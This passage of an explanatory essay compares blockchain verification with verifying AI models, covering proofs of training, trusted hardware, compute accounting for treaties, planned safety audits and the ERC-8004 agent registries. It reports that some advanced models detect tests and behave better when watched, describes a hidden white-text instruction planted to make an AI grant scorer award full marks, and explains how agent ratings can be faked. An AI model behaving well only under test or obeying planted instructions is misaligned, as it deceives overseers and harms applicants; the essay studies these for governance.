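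They are less confident about *backpropagation*, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. They say nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with a million parameters or more, and that failing to produce one would force them to rethink the protocol. Since they also credit VeriLoRA with proving it for much larger models, they presumably mean a proof that covers the original floating-point arithmetic. They list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or around the middle of 2029, if work on all of them goes well.

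*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an older alternative to zero-knowledge proofs. The developer saves copies of the weights during training, and inspectors replay parts of the run on computers that both sides trust. The April survey concludes that both this method and the use of trusted hardware to certify large training runs still require research.

Cryptography can prove some claims about a finished model without using its training history. Xia and colleagues describe a system that proves how well a committed model performs on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, the system took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers. That time doesn't depend on how long the model was trained.

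Proofs about different stages are most useful when they refer to the same commitment, or cryptographic fingerprint. An audit proof and a proof about a user's answer can both be valid even if they involve different sets of weights, but then the audit doesn't apply to that answer. If the fingerprints match, the user knows that the audited model produced the answer. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) therefore argues that researchers need proofs that they can link efficiently, from the choice of data through to the answer.

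### What is in use now

The main AI services don't yet offer customers zero-knowledge proofs with their answers, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which surveyed Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September. The survey estimates that such proofs need roughly five to ten years of research and development. FlashProve, which appeared two months later, suggests that they could be ready sooner, although its overhead of 70 to 95 times is still far too high for routine use.

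According to the same survey, answers certified by trusted hardware should be available within about two to three years, and the delay is due to companies' product decisions, not missing technology. These ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the survey's 20 mechanisms and gave five the same rating.

Anthropic and Google attach digital signatures to some of their models' reasoning. The signatures let each company confirm that the text came from its own service and that nobody has altered it, but they don't prove to an outsider which weights produced it.

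Trusted hardware has gone further. Google's Private AI Compute, described in a November 2025 technical brief, gives a machine the necessary credentials only after checking its attestation. According to noze, Google compares the attestation with its own internal reference values, so an outsider can verify little from this check alone.

Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice let customers check attestations before they send a prompt. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) estimates that providers using trusted hardware handle at most 0.5 per cent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through the large routing service OpenRouter each day. OpenAI said in November that it was testing a similar service. Attestation did not prevent intruders from exploiting badly configured software at both Phala and NEAR AI that autumn.

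Auditors have begun to experiment with similar tools. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a prototype that runs safety tests inside trusted hardware, so that the developer doesn't see the questions and the auditor doesn't see the weights. Harack describes a demonstration in which the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined inspected a program together and then ran it on data that each side kept private. Harack believes the approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but would not rely on current chips to keep secrets from a major power.

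Zero-knowledge proofs of AI are closest to practical use in cryptocurrency lending. Allen and colleagues give the example of Qiro, which runs credit-risk models on borrowers' data and posts proofs on a blockchain. Investors can then check that the specified model produced the scores. Proofs are more practical for credit scoring than for chatbots because a credit model can be far smaller than a language model, and more worthwhile because each score may determine where a lot of money goes.

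## Which of these failures would recur in verifying AI?

The proof behind one of Qiro's credit scores doesn't show whether the borrower gave true figures. So AI verification has the same oracle problem whenever a model works on facts that somebody has to report. With proofs of training, the fact in doubt may be whether the training happened.

### The witness problem

The fingerprints that document a training run all come from the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede that without an independent witness, the developer could produce consistent records of "phantom computations" that never took place. For example, it could hide a data centre's work on a tool for cyberattacks by claiming that the chips spent March training a harmless translation model.

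In large training runs, many machines constantly exchange results over a network, and the proposed remedy is to record this traffic. An auditor installs a *tap*, a passive device that copies the traffic on the cables and keeps hashes of it. When the auditor later asks about a step, the developer has to repeat it and show that it produces the traffic the tap recorded, which would not exist if the run had never happened.

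Somebody has to build the tap and connect it to the right cables. In the stronger version, the auditor owns the tap, so outsiders have to trust the auditor, and the developer has to trust that the tap won't leak secrets. In the weaker version, network cards in the servers record the traffic and sign the record, so everyone has to trust the cards' manufacturer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest the cards for early adopters, but think any system meant to stop well-funded cheats needs taps that the auditor owns.

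Neither version is ready. Nobody has yet built a tap with an open, formally verified design that can hash 400 gigabits of traffic a second. The developer's software also controls which connection carries which data, so the auditor needs an independent way to tell what the recorded bytes represent.

In a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 hardware errors to go unnoticed at the time. A dishonest developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as such errors. A Bitcoin node rejects any block in which it finds an invalid signature, but an auditor who finds a mismatch may have to judge whether it was an accident.

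Thieves stole from KelpDAO by feeding false data to the bridge's only witness, and a tap would be a similar target. But a tap's task is simpler than that of most oracles, since it only records which bytes crossed a cable. An inspector can also visit the building to check it for tampering.

### Proving that nothing else happened

A tap can help confirm the training run that a developer declares, but it can't rule out another run in a building the auditor doesn't know about. Bitcoin avoids this problem because every full node has seen the complete list of payments and can confirm that nobody has already spent a coin. No complete list exists of the world's computations, so a regulator is more like the customers of an exchange, who can confirm the coins the exchange shows them but can't rule out a hidden loan.

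*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford report on AI treaties, describes the same asymmetry. A country can prove it has some AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving it lacks one may take a lot of evidence of different kinds. Inspectors therefore start from the sites a country declares and look separately for signs of undeclared ones. They can also track computing power, which is finite, so the more of it they can account for, the less remains for hidden work.

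Suppose inspectors know that a country has a million advanced chips, and they can account for what 97 per cent of them are doing. The other 30,000 are nearly twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. To leave fewer than 1,000 chips unexplained, the inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent, and their count of the chips would have to be just as accurate. The job also gets harder over time. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that better algorithms will quickly reduce the computing power a given model needs, and that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

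Governments are a long way from this kind of accounting. According to Ansari, neither the European Union, the United States nor the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical check that developers have disclosed all the relevant training runs. A cloud company's billing records cover only its own machines. Software that classifies workloads has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who disguise their work. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but it isn't enough on its own to tell AI training from a climate simulation.

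Ansari argues that treaties don't need tamper-proof hardware, only hardware on which tampering leaves traces. Nuclear inspectors already work in much the same way. Arms control treaties have long relied on imperfect checks. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz said in testimony about a missile treaty that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he thought the treaty's several layers of checks were good enough.

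Whether verification of AI can be "good enough" depends on how much damage one undetected violation could do. Harack and colleagues note that the great powers accepted a ban on biological weapons without any verification, partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. If a single hidden training run could give a country a decisive military advantage, its rivals would want far stronger assurance, and it is hard to see where they would get it.

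### Who would check for everybody else?

Most people won't check proofs of a chatbot's answers, for the same reasons they don't run full nodes. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* suggests that a regulator could do some of the checking. The regulator would ask the provider for the fingerprint of a certified model, send queries, and confirm that this model had answered them. The idea seems sensible, though the foundation has a stake in it because its own network relies on a similar method.

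But it would protect bystanders less well than a full node does. Bitcoin's nodes all check the same blocks, so people who run one also protect people who don't. Each user of an AI service gets different answers, so a provider that could recognise the regulator's queries could use the certified model for those and a cheaper one for the public. The regulator could instead randomly sample a log of everybody's answers, but then customers would have to check that the log is complete by looking for their own answers in it, as an exchange's customers look for their balances in a proof of reserves.

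Software could do the checking automatically, as a light client built into a wallet does. But if the AI company also wrote that software, its customers would be in much the same position as Bybit's signers, who saw only what Safe's web page showed them. Someone else, such as the maker of the web browser, would have to supply the checker.

### Who writes the specification?

In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, one public program checks every developer's proofs. Outsiders can study it, which is an advantage, but a mistake in it, like the equation missing from Zcash's Orchard pool, would affect everyone who relied on it. The developer describes the training procedure in a private specification, and the auditor sees only the specification's fingerprint. A valid proof shows that the developer followed the specification, which could still be a bad one.

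The developer can also prove agreed facts about the plan, such as a limit on computation or the absence of reinforcement learning. Some of these facts depend on judgement. For example, a developer might prove that a public classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, had flagged less than 0.1 per cent of the developer's training data as dangerous biology, but somebody has to build that classifier and choose the threshold. The proof would still be valid if the classifier failed to recognise dangerous instructions in Finnish.

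Most people can't judge such a program any better than they can judge Bitcoin's code, so they would depend just as much on a few experts. Bitcoin's users can at least refuse a new rule and keep running the old software. A government could hardly give AI companies the same freedom over safety rules, so legislators and regulators would have the final say, probably on the advice of those same experts.

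### Who may suspend the rules?

Ansari describes a proposal for chips that stop automatically after a fixed amount of computation. A government might want to exceed the limit to design a vaccine during an epidemic, or to stop a model long before the limit if the model started to attack other computers. Somebody would therefore need the power to lift the limit and to stop the chips early.

Whoever had that power would be a target for deception, as Drift's security council was. An attacker who fooled them could remove the limits or shut down a country's data centres. The division of powers that suits stolen coins would also help here. A few people could order a short halt immediately, while raising a limit would take a slower and more public decision. But even a short halt could be dangerous if hospitals or power companies relied on the same chips, and a country might refuse to let foreigners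 stop its chips at all. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify an agreement on detecting and responding to AI emergencies today, and that "maybe" they could after five years of serious effort.

Mistakes may also be harder to undo than on a blockchain. Ethereum's users could reverse the theft from The DAO because the attacker's ether was locked for weeks. If thieves copy a model's weights, nobody can make them give back every copy.

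### The right model can still behave badly

All these failures concern whether a proof's claim is true and complete. The largest difference between a ledger and an AI model is what a proof can claim about each. Bitcoin's rules fully define a valid payment, but no agreed formula defines a safe or honest model.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) gives the example of a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications and wants to keep the scoring instructions secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. Trusted hardware signs a record that links the application, the model, the instructions and the score. If an applicant appeals, an independent board can check that the agency used the declared model and that no official changed the score afterwards.

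Bicakci adds that none of this certifies that a decision is good. A model that favoured famous universities would still produce a valid record every time. An applicant could also hide an instruction to award full marks in white text on a white page, and the hardware would still sign the resulting score. Bicakci's system screens applications for such tricks, but it does so before the text reaches the protected hardware, and it might miss new ones.

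A proof of one answer shows only that a model with weights θ turned the input x into the output f(θ, x). What users and regulators want is closer to this:

Safe(x, f(θ, x)) is true for every input x

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "safe". Advice on growing bacteria may be harmless to give a biology student and dangerous to give someone planning an attack, and the question may not show which of them is asking. Harack and colleagues leave out agreements solely about beliefs or intentions, because inspectors can verify only what leaves observable evidence.

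Testers also can't try more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs, because a prompt of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10^500 forms.

In Protocolized's *Bridge Atlas Episode 5*, Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation places mathematics and cryptography at one end of a spectrum of trust, and law and reputation at the other. He wants blockchains to move as far as possible towards the mathematical end, but concedes that "Formal verification is hard for AI." Shreya Shankar, who builds systems that use language models to search large collections of documents, describes a more modest method in which people check samples of the output, note why they disagree with it, and estimate how often the system goes wrong. This gives a useful error rate for one kind of task, but doesn't rule out rare and serious failures.

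### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, proposes that powerful AI systems should come with mathematical proofs that they meet requirements written by humans. An advanced AI could search for the program and the proof together. People would not have to trust that AI, because a short, simple program could check the proof. The appeal is the same as with a Bitcoin block, which takes far more computation to produce than to check.

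Critics replied that a proof applies to a mathematical description, not to the world. To prove that a new drug will harm nobody, researchers would need an accurate mathematical model of the human body. Andrew Dickson made a similar objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, treated the description of the world and the definition of acceptable effects as separate parts of the problem. Separating them makes the gap between the description and the world easier to see, but people still have to fill it.

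AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023, so the difficulty of finding them is now a weaker objection to the plan. Deciding what to prove is still difficult. The approach works best for simple requirements. For example, a shop could let an AI model order supplies through a payment program that limits spending to $100 a day. The program's developers could prove that it enforces the limit whatever the model does, but the model could still waste $100 every day.

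Developers and regulators rely on tests to answer broader questions about conduct, but researchers have repeatedly found that advanced models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and that some behave better when they do. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly used software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted.

Matching fingerprints can show that the company hasn't swapped the tested model for another. But if a single model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, its fingerprint will be the same in both settings. Similarly, a proof that every car ran the same software would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the same software ran in tests and on the road.

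### Known companies and inspectors

Other differences make AI easier to verify than a blockchain. Bitcoin lets anyone take part anonymously, so its users pay for enough mining to make an attack unprofitable. The most powerful AI models are trained by only a few known companies. A court can fine them, an inspector can visit their data centres, and their employees can report misconduct. Checks on AI therefore don't have to work without governments or courts, and can use cryptography where it works well while leaving the rest to people with legal powers.

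These powers help only if governments use them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that no country has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. The advantages also apply mainly to training the largest models, which by the Oxford report's estimate takes tens of thousands of chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can modify it for a few thousand dollars on ordinary hardware.

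### The audits now planned

For now, governments are relying mostly on auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an AI safety agreement with six American companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

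The Accord had no deadlines at first, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since accepted some. By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

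Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The public will have to trust these auditors to choose tests that matter, since there is no formula for safety to test against, and to give bad news to a company that pays them. Accounting firms face the same conflict with ordinary companies, and FTX's auditors didn't prevent its collapse. Many audited cryptocurrency platforms lost money through weaknesses that their auditors had not been asked to examine. An AI company could similarly limit its auditor to tests it expects to pass.

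Auditors in turn have to trust the company to show them the right model and all the relevant records. Cryptographic fingerprints can help confirm that the model is the right one, but no cryptographic tool makes the auditor more competent or independent.

### "Trustless agents"

While governments turn to auditors, some developers are trying to bring AI to blockchains, where users can be anonymous. An AI *agent* is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, such as buying data or hiring another agent. In August 2025, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed an Ethereum standard called "Trustless Agents", meant to help agents with unknown owners decide whether to deal with one another.

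The standard describes three public registries. One lists agents and their contact details, one stores ratings from their clients, and one is for independent checks of their work. These checks could use zero-knowledge proofs, trusted hardware, or validators who repeat the task and lose a deposit if they lie. The first draft also allowed the validator to be "a single centralized trusted agent". Under that draft, users had to confirm for themselves that an agent controlled the web address it gave, because an automatic check would have needed an oracle.

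The registries for identities and ratings opened in January 2026, but a third registry, for independent checks, did not. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that the designers had withdrawn that third registry for rework by September. The official version of "Trustless Agents" therefore lacks the part that could have carried proofs, leaving a public reputation system.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

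| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first coins from the same source. This suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, since strangers can get their first coins from the same exchange. *AgentValve* (2026) more cautiously calls these reviewers participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns". Other evidence also indicates that the ratings are hollow, as at least 98.7 per cent of them on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. A separate count, *Does ERC-8004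 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that 95 per cent of about 34,000 agents had no clients.

One person can change a score easily. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

v = (n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. The contracts allow enormous positive and negative numbers. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

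Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop that attack but not a slower one. An agent with five ratings averaging 70 would need ten perfect scores to raise its average to 90, and these cost about three cents in total on Base. A median would resist extreme values, as it does for price oracles, but only while most ratings are honest, and anyone can open any number of accounts. The contracts stop owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do it from a new account.

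Little money is at risk so far. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, but that was still 259 times the cost of changing its score.

A version of the standard on Ethereum's own site discloses these limits. It warns that fake reviewers remain possible and that the standard "cannot cryptographically guarantee" that an agent's advertised abilities work and are not malicious. A commenter in the forum thread *ERC-8004* complained that the title promised too much and that the proposal was really a registry of service addresses. That seems right, and the title matters because people may see the word "trustless" and not read the warnings.

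Singh argues in the standard's defence that it was never presented as making reputation impossible to fake, only as putting the evidence in one public place. But even an honestly earned reputation may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves now. The agent's owner can sell its identity, reviews included, to a stranger, and an update to the underlying model can suddenly change its behaviour.

Singh recommends counting only ratings from known clients or those with proof of payment. Known clients are a good filter, but using them again requires deciding whom to trust. Proof of payment is weaker than it looks, because an owner with two accounts can pay one from the other, lose only the fee, and post a rating with a genuine receipt.
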